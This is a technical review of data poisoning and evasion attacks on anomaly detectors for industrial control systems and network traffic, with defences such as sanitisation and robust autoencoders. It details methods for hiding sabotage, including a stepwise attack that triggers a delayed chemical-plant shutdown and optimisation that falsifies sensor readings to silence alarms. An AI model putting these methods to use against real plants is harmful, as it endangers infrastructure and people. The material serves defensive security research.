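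For each algorithm, poison made for a short window worked on a detector with a longer one in nine out of ten combinations. Poison made for a long window seldom worked on a detector with a shorter one. An attacker who does not know the window length would therefore do better to assume a short one. In these tests, all the poison was added at once, without checking whether the detector would have rejected some of it, so real transfer rates may be lower.

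Changing the type of network hindered the attack much more. In 70 combinations of settings, poison made for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network. The poison reduced that network's error by a similar amount, but not to below the threshold. Keeping the type of network secret might therefore help, at least until the attacker builds poison that works on several types at once.

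### A plant that reacts to the poison

In experiments on recorded data, false readings don't affect the rest of the plant. In a working plant, the controller acts on them, which changes other signals that the detector monitors. The false readings may shut the plant down before the attack begins.

Kravchik and colleagues studied this using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a stripper and a compressor. It has 41 measurements and 12 variables that the controllers can adjust, such as valve positions. The plant shuts down if pressures, temperatures or liquid levels go outside their safe limits.

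The attacker's goal was to cause a shutdown away from the falsified sensor and after the false readings had ended, so that the cause would be hard to trace. One attack adds 7 units to the reported flow out of the separator for just under three hours. It works as follows:

1. The controller sees too much flow and closes a valve.
2. The real flow falls, liquid builds up in the separator, and the controller gradually opens the valve again to control the level.
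3. When the false readings stop, the reported flow suddenly drops to its true value.
4. The controller opens the valve further, and a surge of liquid pushes the stripper above its safe level.

Small changes to a sensor had no lasting effect because the controllers corrected for them, and large ones caused an immediate shutdown. The same attack could also succeed or fail depending on when it started. Earlier poison made shutdowns more likely, even from weaker attacks.

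The attacker therefore needed two predictive models. A neural network forecast how the other signals would respond to each poisoned sample, so that the attacker could check whether the detector would flag it. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, estimated the chance of a shutdown. The attacker injected poison only when this chance was below 40% and launched the attack only when it was above 80%.

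With this preparation, interpolation hid all four planned attacks, using 11, 5, 4 and 4 poisoned samples. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alarms per attack. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks, and for the fourth it raised alarms only immediately before the shutdown, too late to help an operator. Back-gradient optimisation had worked, though erratically, on recorded signals from the same process, but was too unpredictable to use on the running simulation.

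These successes show that feedback control does not rule out poisoning, but the attacks required a lot of knowledge. The researchers built the shutdown predictors from about 26,000 simulated cases. Nobody could run that many trials on a real plant without being noticed, so an attacker would need an accurate simulator of the target. The predictors' F1 scores ranged from 0.75 to 1. The paper reports one outcome per attack and gives no success rate over repeated attempts. The detector modelled only three or four signals, and its training data included light disturbances, which may have made it more tolerant of unusual behaviour.

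### Making periodic retraining safer

Kravchik and colleagues test three defences. The simplest is to lower the threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. For SWaT attack 7, the attacker needed more samples as the threshold fell, and below a certain point the attack became impossible to hide. A threshold of 0.05 caused no false alarms on SWaT, so this defence has little downside there. A plant with noisier or faster-changing signals might not be able to set the threshold that low without causing false alarms.

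A longer window also made most SWaT attacks harder to hide by poisoning and hardly affected ordinary detection, with the average F1 falling from 0.846 with a window of one step to 0.824 with 40. But longer windows did not always help. On recorded Tennessee Eastman signals, back-gradient optimisation needed 10 to 55 samples to hide one attack with a window of two steps, but only one sample with a window of 12 or 22.

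The third defence runs two detectors with different windows and raises an alarm if either finds an anomaly. On synthetic data, hiding a deviation of 0.5 took 8 samples against a 2-step detector, 5 against a 22-step detector and 62 against both together. Hiding a deviation of 0.4 from the pair took 12 samples. The defence slows poisoning but does not prevent it. The researchers tried only one pair of windows and only the interpolation algorithm. Given the transfer results, combining two different types of network might work better, but they did not test this.

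Another option, and the main recommendation in 2020, is to model more of the plant, so that an attacker with one sensor would have to keep many related signals consistent. The later papers model at most four of SWaT's 51 signals and do not examine whether poisoning becomes harder with more signals. This is a significant gap because many real detectors monitor far more than four.

### Later work on detectors that keep learning

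Few studies have followed up directly on plant detectors. Ozbek and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers had studied corrupted training data in industrial systems much less than evasion, and their own experiments used models trained once on contaminated archives. Work on other systems that keep learning is relevant to some of the defences, though.

One such defence is to screen new data and retrain only on data that raise no alarm. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tests a more sensitive screen than a fixed threshold, on models that predict how a simulated robot will move. The screen adds up prediction errors over time, so many small deviations can together raise an alarm. It detected aggressive poison fairly well, with an AUROC of 86%. When the attacker prioritised stealth, the AUROC fell to 51% and 52% on two tasks, close to chance. Plants may differ, but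 the result suggests that adding up errors is not enough by itself to keep stealthy poison out of the retraining data.

Drift detectors, which signal when data have changed enough to justify retraining, do not seem to be reliable poison detectors either. In tests on traffic from internet-connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found no overlap between drift alarms and training samples with false labels. When the attacker instead added noise to 40% of the samples, only one of 24 drift alarms for a standard model fell on a poisoned sample. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers affect the accompanying drift detectors differently, so a defender has to test the two together.

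Stored data also need protection, because many systems mix old examples into each round of retraining so that the model does not forget them. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) attacked this store in a network intrusion classifier. Flipping labels with a budget of 1% cut accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as retraining with no stored examples. A hidden trigger was harder to notice, because overall accuracy stayed above 97% while 95–100% of marked attacks got through. An autoencoder has no labels to flip, but the old data in its training set similarly stabilise it, and an attacker who could edit them would not need to evade the alarm.

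It is also unclear how long poison lasts. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of training rounds from those who continue for as long as the system learns. The attacks in the plant experiments are of the first kind. Kravchik and colleagues expect normal drift to remove the poison's effect eventually, but they did not measure how quickly it fades once the sensor reports true values again. If it fades within a few rounds, the attacker has to attack soon after poisoning or keep falsifying the sensor's readings.

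A guarantee would have to cover an attacker who adjusts the poison after each update. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) offers certificates for this case. Like the traffic model for the centroid detector, it assumes that each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. That assumption suits web requests better than a hijacked sensor, which can falsify every new record while the other sensors report correctly. A useful guarantee for a plant would therefore probably have to limit how far one sensor can depart from the others.

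## Eleven detectors trained on contaminated water-treatment data

In the plant experiments above, the attacker calculated each poisoned sample for one type of autoencoder. Training data can also be contaminated by accident, for example when data exported from a plant's archive includes an attack that nobody noticed. Ozbek and colleagues used the SWaT records to measure how much this contamination harms eleven kinds of detector.

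### Three kinds of contamination

They pooled 449,919 readings of 44 signals, 12.14% of them from attacks, and split them at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Most of the detectors learn from the roughly 277,000 normal readings in the training set, and the contamination comes from the roughly 38,000 attack readings in the same set.

Random injection adds randomly chosen attack readings from this stock to the normal readings. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. Feature noise slightly alters some of the normal readings without adding any. The number of readings added or altered equals 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean pool. Testing all eleven detectors with three random seeds produced 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

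For every run, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on clean, labelled validation data, then applied it to clean test data. The table gives each detector's F1 after clean training and its largest drop in F1 under any kind and amount of contamination.

| Detector | What it scores | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
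| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density around a reading, relative to that around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | How much the directions to 10 neighbours vary | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
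| One-class SVM | Position relative to the boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Distance from the main components | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | Rarity of each signal's value by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | Distance from the large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to separate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
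| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre that ignores the outermost readings | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

Four of the five detectors that performed best on clean data got much worse with 1% random injection, the smallest amount tested. F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%.

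At their lowest scores, LOF, ABOD and KNN had become useless. A detector that raised an alarm at every reading would have 12.14% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.22.

The detectors that contamination affected least were less accurate even after clean training. The isolation forest, for example, missed 42% of attack readings, compared with 14% for LOF. Still, an operator who doubts that the archived training data is clean has good reason to prefer PCA, which has the highest F1 in the last column and took only 1.5 seconds to train.

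Feature noise had little effect on any detector, which is unsurprising because the noise was weak. Its standard deviation was 15% of each signal's standard deviation, so adding it to 10% of the readings raises a signal's overall variance by only about 0.2%. A biased sensor or deliberate falsification could have a much larger effect.

### Why 1% is enough to blind a nearest-neighbour detector

Suppose a KNN detector is trained on 1,000 normal tank levels, one at each millimetre from 1 to 1,000, and its anomaly score is the distance from a new reading to the fifth-nearest training reading. If the level reads 2,000 during an attack, the fifth-nearest training reading is 996, so the score is 1,004. A normal reading of 500 scores only 2, because its five nearest training readings are 498 to 502.

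If the training data also contains five readings from an earlier attack, at 1,998 to 2,002, the attack reading's score drops from 1,004 to 2. The normal reading has the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A detector that measures distance from the average is barely affected, because the five extra readings move the average only from 500.5 to 508, which reduces the attack's distance from it by 0.5%.

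A similar calculation suggests why 1% contamination was enough on SWaT. To save computing time, KNN, LOF and ABOD were trained on samples of 50,000 readings, so 1% contamination means about 500 attack readings. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, which gives an average of about 14 readings per attack, and KNN needs only five. Long attacks contribute more than 14 and supply most of the attack readings in the test set.

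LOF and ABOD have the same weakness. LOF compares the density of readings around a point with the density around its neighbours, so an attack reading in a sparse group can look normal if its neighbours are equally isolated. ABOD relies on the fact that all other points lie in roughly the same direction from a distant point. When other attack readings surround that point, the directions vary as they do for a normal reading.

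The stable detectors summarise many readings at once. Each of the isolation forest's 100 trees uses 256 readings. At 1% contamination, only two or three of these come from attacks, so a few random cuts still separate an attack reading from the rest. For PCA, readings from dozens of different attacks add a little variance in many directions, so they are unlikely to rotate any one component much. This stability might not hold under a directed attack, since chaff along a single flow made PCA miss 28% of floods on Abilene.

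The one-class SVM's result is harder to explain, because its ν was 0.01, low enough that 1% of the training records could hold all the weight in its decision function. Its kernel width may be the reason. The default setting ties the width to the spread of the data across all 44 signals, so a reading abnormal in only a few signals still counts as similar to many normal ones. The injected readings then cannot easily form a separate region.

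Random injection adds single seconds from different moments, so the LSTM autoencoder's contaminated windows do not show 30 consecutive seconds of any attack. Learning to rebuild these jumbled windows may have taught the network to rebuild almost anything, which could explain why the first 1% of contamination caused nearly all of its largest loss. No experiment checked this explanation.

### Weaknesses in the benchmark

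SWaT readings are a second apart, so neighbouring ones are often nearly identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. This probably raises clean F1 scores, because most normal test readings have a near-copy in the training data. It probably also exaggerates the damage from contamination, because the injected readings come from the same attacks as those in the test set, often from a few seconds earlier or later. The results therefore show how well contamination hides more of the same attack, rather than a new attack that looks different and has no near-copies in the training data.

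The normal data for the LSTM autoencoder stayed in time order, which avoids part of the problem. However, the contaminating readings came from the randomly split pool, which covers the whole attack period, and the test data were the second half of that period. The contaminated network could therefore have trained on some of the readings it was later tested on.

The tuning also favours the two neural models. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM version, then ranked the finalists partly by their F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection. The only other detectors they tuned were PCA and the one-class SVM. The neural models' results under similarity-targeted injection therefore partly reflect this selection. The ranking did not use random injection, so the LSTM's collapse under random injection is more informative.

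Similarity-targeted injection usually did less damage than random injection at low budgets, but it is a weak form of targeting. It picks the attack readings nearest the overall average and leaves the more distant attacks without neighbours. A 10% budget uses 72% of the available attack readings, so both methods add mostly the same ones if contamination happens before the data is sampled down to 50,000. This may be why LOF, KNN and ABOD withstood similarity-targeted injection at low budgets but failed at higher ones.

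No attack in the benchmark adapts to the detector, so a small drop in performance shows that a detector tolerates careless data handling, but is little evidence that it would withstand deliberate poisoning. The benchmark also uses a clean validation set, which operators may not have. An operator who had one would see F1 fall from 0.88 to 0.40 and know that something was wrong with the training data. Operators with no labelled attacks are most at risk, because they would have to set the threshold from the contaminated readings.

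### Letting time slices vote

An operator who suspects the archive is contaminated could try to clean it first, but for a neighbour-based detector the cleaning has to be almost complete. At 10% contamination, the 50,000 readings include roughly 130 from each attack, and the operator would have to remove about 97% of them to leave fewer than the five neighbours KNN uses. Using more neighbours would relax this requirement, but the detector would also overlook larger groups of genuine anomalies.

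The sanitisation method that Kloft and Laskov criticised relies on attacks being brief. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, applied it to 500 hours of traffic from three web and mailing-list servers:

1. Cut the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and train a small model on each, giving 100 models.
2. Have every model judge each packet from the next 100 hours.
3. Discard a packet if the share of models that flag it exceeds a limit V.
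4. Train the final detector on the remaining packets and test it on the last 100 hours.

The method assumes that any one attack appears in a limited share of the slices, but it doesn't need an estimate of how many packets are bad. With V at 0.35, the method keeps a malicious packet only if at least 65% of the models have learned to classify it as normal. Weighting each model's vote by the number of packets it was trained on worked slightly better than counting all votes equally.

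The training traffic already contained real attacks on forum software, and similar ones appeared in the test data. Without cleaning, the detector Anagram, which looks for unusual byte sequences, caught none of them on any server. After cleaning, it caught all of them, with false-positive rates of 0.34% or less. The detection rates of a second detector, Payl, rose from 0%, 40% and 64% on the three servers to 77%, 61% and 87%, but its false-positive rate also rose on two of them. The researchers chose V to maximise detection, which an operator without labelled attacks could not do directly. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, they later tried to remove the need for manual calibration.

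Cretu and colleagues also tested deliberate contamination. When they put the same attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final detector, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. Varying the malicious code from copy to copy worked less well for the attacker than repeating one packet. The models flagged all 100 variants in the second set of data, even though each model had trained on 20 others.

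Their remedy is for sites to share models of their discarded traffic. A poisoned site then removes any training data that match another site's discards. This restored detection to 100% on all three servers, but in these tests only one site was poisoned at a time, and the others had already seen and filtered the attack. The placed packets were also ordinary attack packets, not ones crafted to look normal to the small models, as in Kloft and Laskov's objection.

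This method is well suited to finding a forgotten attack in a plant's archive, because the attack would fill only one or two slices. It would work less well against an attacker who has controlled a sensor for months, since the tampering would appear in most slices. Sharing discards between plants might not help in that case, because another plant's sensors and normal ranges would be different.

### Splitting each record into a clean part and a remainder

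A defender can also leave suspect records in the training set and limit what the detector learns from them. Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, split the data matrix X into a part L that an autoencoder can rebuild and a remainder S that should be mostly zeros:

minimise ‖L − D(E(L))‖₂ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to X = L + S

Here E compresses the data, D rebuilds them and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. Training starts with S at zero and alternates between two steps. The first trains the autoencoder on X − S. The second sets S to the difference between X and the rebuilt data, with each entry moved towards zero by λ, or set to zero if its absolute value is less than λ.

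With λ = 0.1, for example, a difference of 0.05 becomes zero and a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.4. The next round subtracts that 0.4 from the data, so the autoencoder receives a value only 0.1 away from its last reconstruction. In the first round, S is zero, so an extreme value affects the autoencoder in full. From the second round on, the value it receives differs from its last reconstruction by at most λ, however extreme the original value is.

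This version suits isolated errors, such as a few bad pixels. Another version of the penalty suits records that are anomalous as a whole, and treats each record's differences as one group. It shrinks the group's combined length, and sets the whole group to zero if that length is at most λ.

The method does not take a contamination rate as an input, but λ has a similar role. A small λ puts much of the data into S, including unusual normal records, and a large one leaves the outliers in the training data. Zhou and Paffenroth suggest tuning λ to the false-alarm rate or to some other task. They tested the method on 50,000 handwritten digits with added noise and outliers, such as a 7 among 2s, but not on poison crafted against the autoencoder. A careful attacker could keep each difference below λ, so that the poison stays in L and the autoencoder trains on all of it. The attacker could then repeat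 this as the model shifts, much as in the boiling-frog attacks.

### Guessing the labels during training

Both methods above try to suppress the anomalies in the training data. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that instead uses them to train the detector what to reject. The anomalies are unlabeled, so the method estimates the labels during training.

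It gives each record two losses, one that is low for normal records and one that is low for anomalies. For Deep SVDD, the first is the squared distance from the centre and the second is 1 divided by that squared distance. The first loss minus the second gives a score, which is higher for records that look more like anomalies. A record with a squared distance of 0.5 scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and one with a squared distance of 4 scores 4 − 0.25 = 3.75.

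The defender has to assume a contamination rate α. In each small batch of training data, the method ranks the records by this difference and labels the top fraction α as anomalies. It then updates the network to move the labelled anomalies away from the centre and the other records towards it, and repeats with the next batch. A "soft" version applies an equal mix of both losses to the suspected anomalies, in case some are normal. After training, the detector scores new inputs with the normal loss alone.

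In most tests, the assumed and true contamination rates were both 10%. The table shows AUROC for the NTL detector, which learns by comparing altered versions of each input. "Removal" is an older approach that repeatedly discards suspected anomalies.

| Training data and method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| 10% anomalies, no defence | 91.3% | 85.0% |
| 10% anomalies, removal | 93.5% | 89.1% |
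| 10% anomalies, guessed labels | 94.9% | 92.9% |

The method also improved most results on 30 tabular data sets, such as raising F1 on thyroid records from 43% to 82%. But firm labels can make detection worse when the guesses are wrong. On a data set of letters, they lowered F1 from 36% to 25%, while soft labels raised it to 46%. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, firm labels lowered AUROC from 76% to 60%, while soft labels raised it to 79%.

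On CIFAR-10 with firm labels, an error of five percentage points in α lowered AUROC by at most 1.4 points. The contamination consisted of randomly chosen anomalies, except in the tabular data and one image set, where it consisted of test anomalies with heavy random noise added. These noisy anomalies may have helped the method because they still resembled the ones it later had to detect.

Qiu and colleagues did not test contamination from an attacker, who could exploit the method's fixed quota. If α is 10%, the method labels exactly ten records in every hundred as anomalies, even when all hundred are normal. An attacker could fill those ten places with conspicuously abnormal records, so that the method treats better-disguised poison as normal.

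### Cleaning without a contamination rate

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, try to avoid this quota. They train an autoencoder for only ten rounds, while it is still unstable, and after each round measure the cosine similarity between every record and its reconstruction, which depends on the angle between the two but not their size. Each record's score is the standard deviation of the changes in its similarity from round to round. They then use an isolation forest to find scores in sparsely populated ranges and delete the records that have them. The defender can train any detector on the remaining records.

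The defender does not have to supply a contamination rate, but the researchers note that an isolation forest estimates one internally if the defender doesn't.

They tested eight detectors on ten data sets, mostly network traffic and images, and report that F1 improved by 11.2% on average. The gains were largest where the SWaT benchmark suggests they would be. On the KDD network data, LOF's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.76 while the autoencoder's stayed at 0.93. The two results tables differ on individual data sets, apparently because the entries in one are shifted by a column, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

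Cleaning worked less well when contamination exceeded about 23%, since anomalies are then no longer rare. It also discarded up to 10% of the normal records, and removed some even from clean data. The discarded records might come from uncommon plant states, such as a start-up, and a detector trained without them would raise false alarms when those states occur.

Masakuna and colleagues name stealthy poisoning as one of the threats they want to counter, but they contaminated their data only with anomalies sampled from the data sets. As with DBSCAN, an attacker might get records past the cleaning by adding many near-identical ones, whose scores would form their own dense group. LOF and KNN also miss attack readings that form such a group.

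## Evading autoencoders with altered sensor readings and network traffic

To evade a trained autoencoder, an attacker has to alter a malicious input so that the model reconstructs it accurately and the input still does the intended harm. How hard this is depends mostly on which parts of the input the attacker can change. In an industrial plant, the attacker may be able to change the readings of a few sensors. On a computer network, the attacker can change packets only in ways that the target will still accept.

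### Lowering the reconstruction error

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, write the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation. If x holds the readings of n sensors during an intrusion, δ is the attacker's change to them and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x + δ, the attacker has to

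minimise (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))², subject to δ ∈ C and no alarm on x + δ

The set C contains the changes the attacker can make, so δᵢ must be zero for any sensor the attacker cannot alter. In a running plant, the attacker also has to find δ before the next reading is due.

Suppose three gauges along a pipe normally show the same pressure, on a scale where the average is 0. A small linear autoencoder compresses the three readings to their mean and rebuilds each as that mean. The detector raises an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds 0.5. During an intrusion the gauges read 3, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1, the errors are 2, −1 and −1, and the mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.

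If the attacker controls only the first gauge, the gradient of the score with respect to that gauge's reading is two thirds of its error, or 4/3. A step of size 1.5 against the gradient lowers the reported pressure by 2. The gauges now report 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.22 and the alarm stops. The real pressure at the first gauge is still 3.

Replaying an old reading could have failed here. If all three gauges showed −3 at the same time yesterday, replaying that value on the first one gives −3, 0 and 0, which scores 2, as high as the true readings. The value is normal by itself but does not match the other gauges. Altering one gauge may also not be enough. If the intrusion raises the second gauge to 2 as well, the best false value for the first is 1, and the score is still 0.67.

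### Concealment on two water networks

In Erba and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sits between the plant's controllers and its control room. Commands to pumps and valves cause the damage, so the attacker can change the reported readings without reducing it. In the plant poisoning experiments, by contrast, the controllers received the same false values as the detector.

The target is an autoencoder that Riccardo Taormina and Stefano Galelli designed for water networks. It averages the squared error over all sensors and the last few time steps, and flags a time step when this average exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. Erba and colleagues tested it on BATADAL, which has 43 simulated variables recorded every 15 minutes, and on 82 sensors of the WADI testbed, recorded every second. It flagged 60% of the time steps during unconcealed intrusions on BATADAL and 68% on WADI.

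The white-box attacker knows the model and its threshold and can run a private copy. The attack finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps the one that lowers the overall error most. It repeats this with whichever sensor now has the largest error until the score drops below the threshold or it runs out of allowed attempts.

The black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and cannot query it, because a failed query could raise an alarm. The attacker records normal traffic from the plant and trains a separate autoencoder on it. During the intrusion, the attacker feeds the abnormal readings through this autoencoder and sends its output to the control room. The autoencoder has learned how the sensors normally relate to one another, so it changes abnormal readings to be more consistent with each other.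 Finally, the attacker rounds pump and valve states to whole numbers and makes the related readings agree, for example by setting a pump's speed to zero if the pump is off.

The table shows the share of intrusion time steps that the detector flagged under each attack.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (60% without concealment), all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
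| 10 | 78% | 22% | 35% |
| 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| Those of one controller | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI (68% without concealment), all 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 87% | 7% | 41% |
| 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| Those of one controller | 64% | 12% | 36% |

An attacker who controls every sensor does not need machine learning, because they can replay readings from a normal day, which are consistent with one another. If the attacker controls only some sensors, the replayed readings conflict with the genuine ones and can make the intrusion easier to detect. In most of the settings Erba and colleagues tested, replay increased detection when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the signals. They conclude that this is always the case, but on WADI, replaying four sensors cut detection from 68% to 44%.

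The white-box attack on WADI worked as well with control of 20 sensors as with control of all 82. Knowing the detector helped more on WADI than on BATADAL, where attacks with and without that knowledge did equally well, whether the attacker controlled every sensor or only those of one controller.

The results for 4, 10 and 20 sensors are optimistic for the attacker, because the researchers picked the sensors that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often. The results for a single controller are closer to a break-in at one remote station, but the black-box attacker could still read every signal in the plant. When the attacker could both read and change only that controller's signals, the detector flagged 39% of time steps on BATADAL and 45% on WADI.

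The black-box attack lowered detection to 25% on BATADAL and 24% on WADI using only a tenth of the normal data. (With a twentieth, the paper reports 24% for WADI in the main text but 50% in an appendix.) The attack takes a few milliseconds per time step, whereas the white-box search took 0.6 seconds on average on WADI, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds, so it would sometimes miss the one-second deadline.

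The same black-box output also worked on detectors built from other networks. When the attacker controlled all sensors, it reduced detection on BATADAL from 63% to 12% for an LSTM and from 67% to 18% for a convolutional network. By contrast, poison made for an autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network in the plant experiments. The difference makes sense because poison has to change a particular model's weights, whereas readings that look normal should score as normal on any detector that has learned the plant's normal behaviour.

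These percentages count time steps, but an operator needs only one alarm to notice an intrusion. If the detector flags 12% of a ten-minute intrusion on WADI, it raises an alarm during 72 of the 600 seconds. The averages could also combine intrusions that went completely undetected with others that stayed visible. A live test on the WADI testbed gives clearer evidence: the detector caught four of five manipulations without concealment, and none when either attack was used to conceal them. However, the attacker in that test controlled all 62 monitored sensors, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network.

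### A detector that predicts the next reading

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker the harder goal of hiding an intrusion for its entire duration. Their detector is an LSTM network that predicts the plant's next readings from earlier ones. It adds up each signal's prediction errors over the last ten time steps and raises an alarm if the sum for any signal passes its threshold. An attacker therefore cannot offset a large error on one signal with small errors on others, as would be possible if the detector averaged errors over all sensors.

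False readings are harder to find when the detector relies on prediction, because it checks each reading and also uses it to predict the next one. Suppose a simple detector expects every reading to equal the previous one, and the readings are 10, 10 and 13, so that the errors are 0 and 3. Raising the second reading to 13 removes the error at the third reading but creates an equal error at the second. On SWaT, steps that followed the gradient often increased the detection score for this reason. Zizzo and colleagues addressed this with an optimiser that tries several step sizes in each round and then chooses one.

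In a simpler attack, the attacker replaces a sensor reading with the detector's own prediction. If the network predicts a level of 500 next, the attacker reports 500, and the error on that sensor is zero. This requires a copy of the network but no model of the plant. It does not directly prevent alarms on sensors the attacker does not control, so the researchers often used it as a starting point for the optimiser.

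The optimiser needs much more knowledge. The attacker knows how the plant will evolve during the intrusion, apart from random sensor noise, and starts sending false readings up to 400 seconds beforehand. To choose which sensors to falsify, the attack starts with the one furthest above its threshold, adds others until the alarms stop, and then drops any that are unnecessary.

| | 12 continuous signals | 26 signals, including pumps and valves |
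|---|---|---|
| Intrusions detected without concealment (of 34) | 24 | 29 |
| Detected intrusions that the attack hid completely | 23 | 27 |
| Signals compromised, on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Concealments that still worked on a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

In one intrusion meant to drain a tank, two level gauges and two flow meters triggered alarms, and falsifying one of the level gauges silenced all four. The autoencoder uses that gauge to predict the other readings, so a suitable false level moves its predictions closer to their actual values. With continuous data, hiding an intrusion that set off alarms on fewer than six signals required compromising 1.4 signals on average, compared with 5.63 for the other intrusions.

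Replay did much worse here too. With all 26 signals monitored, it had to change 10.26 of them on average and failed to hide six intrusions. When the attacker controlled only the continuous sensors, it hid just two intrusions, because the recorded values did not match the real states of the pumps and valves.

As a simple precaution, an operator could keep the detector's weights secret or run several separately trained copies. This might help because a retrained detector with the same design and training data as the original noticed 5 of the 23 concealed intrusions in one setting and 12 of the 27 in the other (last row of the table). An attacker with the same data could also train several copies and optimise against all of them, but Zizzo and colleagues did not test such an attack. Neither they nor Erba and colleagues evaluated any defence.

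### Physical limits on false readings

Both attacks assume that the false readings only have to deceive the detector. An attacker has far fewer options if the same readings must also mislead a controller into causing the damage. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study of an autoencoder on SWaT in which the readings had to do both. The attacker in that study found no effective evasion, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. A reading false enough to make a controller overfill a tank will usually also set off an alarm, unless the attacker has first poisoned the detector. An operator can impose this constraint by authenticating the messages from the controllers to the control room, so that attackers can only falsify readings at the sensors themselves.

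Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, distinguish the relations that false readings must preserve. Spatial consistency means that sensors agree with one another at any moment. Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from the last, including when the false data begin and end. A replayed level of 600 right after a genuine level of 400 violates temporal consistency even if the recording is smooth. Readings also have statistical properties, such as a typical amount of noise, which a constant false value lacks.

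These relations between sensors help a detector only if it checks them. The published detector PASAD judges each sensor separately, so a false reading does not have to agree with the rest of the plant. Erba and Tippenhauer used replayed values, constant values and values with simulated noise to attack four published plant detectors that do not use deep learning. Three were vulnerable, and constant values could reduce detection to zero, although a person looking at the screen would notice a frozen gauge. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute the fourth detector's resistance to the consistency properties it verifies. Replaying recorded values may be enough to evade detectors that do not check consistency, but evading one that does requires something like the optimisation in the other two studies.

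### Traffic features have to become packets

An attacker on a computer network usually creates the traffic, so it does not have to preserve physical relations between sensors, but it must follow the network's protocols and still achieve the attacker's purpose. Kitsune, which Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues described in 2018, uses an ensemble of autoencoders to detect anomalous traffic in real time. To evade an ensemble, an attacker has to lower the combined score, but a change that lowers one autoencoder's error may raise another's.

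Aditya Kuppa and colleagues studied black-box attacks on deep anomaly detectors in 2019. An attacker who can see a detector's anomaly scores can try random changes and keep those that lower the score, though each failed attempt risks an alarm. Otherwise, the attacker can develop the attack on a substitute detector trained on similar traffic and hope it also deceives the real one.

A network traffic detector rarely takes raw packets as input. Software first turns them into features such as counts, average sizes and time gaps. An attacker who optimises these features directly may produce values that no real traffic could have. For example, a connection of 100 packets averaging 60 bytes has a total of 6,000 bytes. If the optimiser lowers the average to 50 but leaves the packet count and total unchanged, no connection can match the result. Even a consistent change may be useless to the attacker,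 who can pad a packet but cannot remove the bytes that carry an exploit. Similarly, a flood that slows down to look normal may no longer overwhelm its target.

PANDA, an attack that Subrat Kumar Swain and colleagues published in 2024, tries to keep the link to real packets. It writes each packet as 235 bits covering the time since the previous packet, the network addresses and ports, and the packet's length. A stack of 235 packets becomes a square black-and-white image, and someone can in principle convert the image back into packets. PANDA trains an autoencoder on images of harmless traffic as a substitute detector. It then changes only the first 32 columns, which hold the time gaps, so that addresses and contents stay as they were. The step that would lower the reconstruction error L is

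x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x)) · M

where M is 1 in the timing columns and 0 elsewhere, and the result is clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

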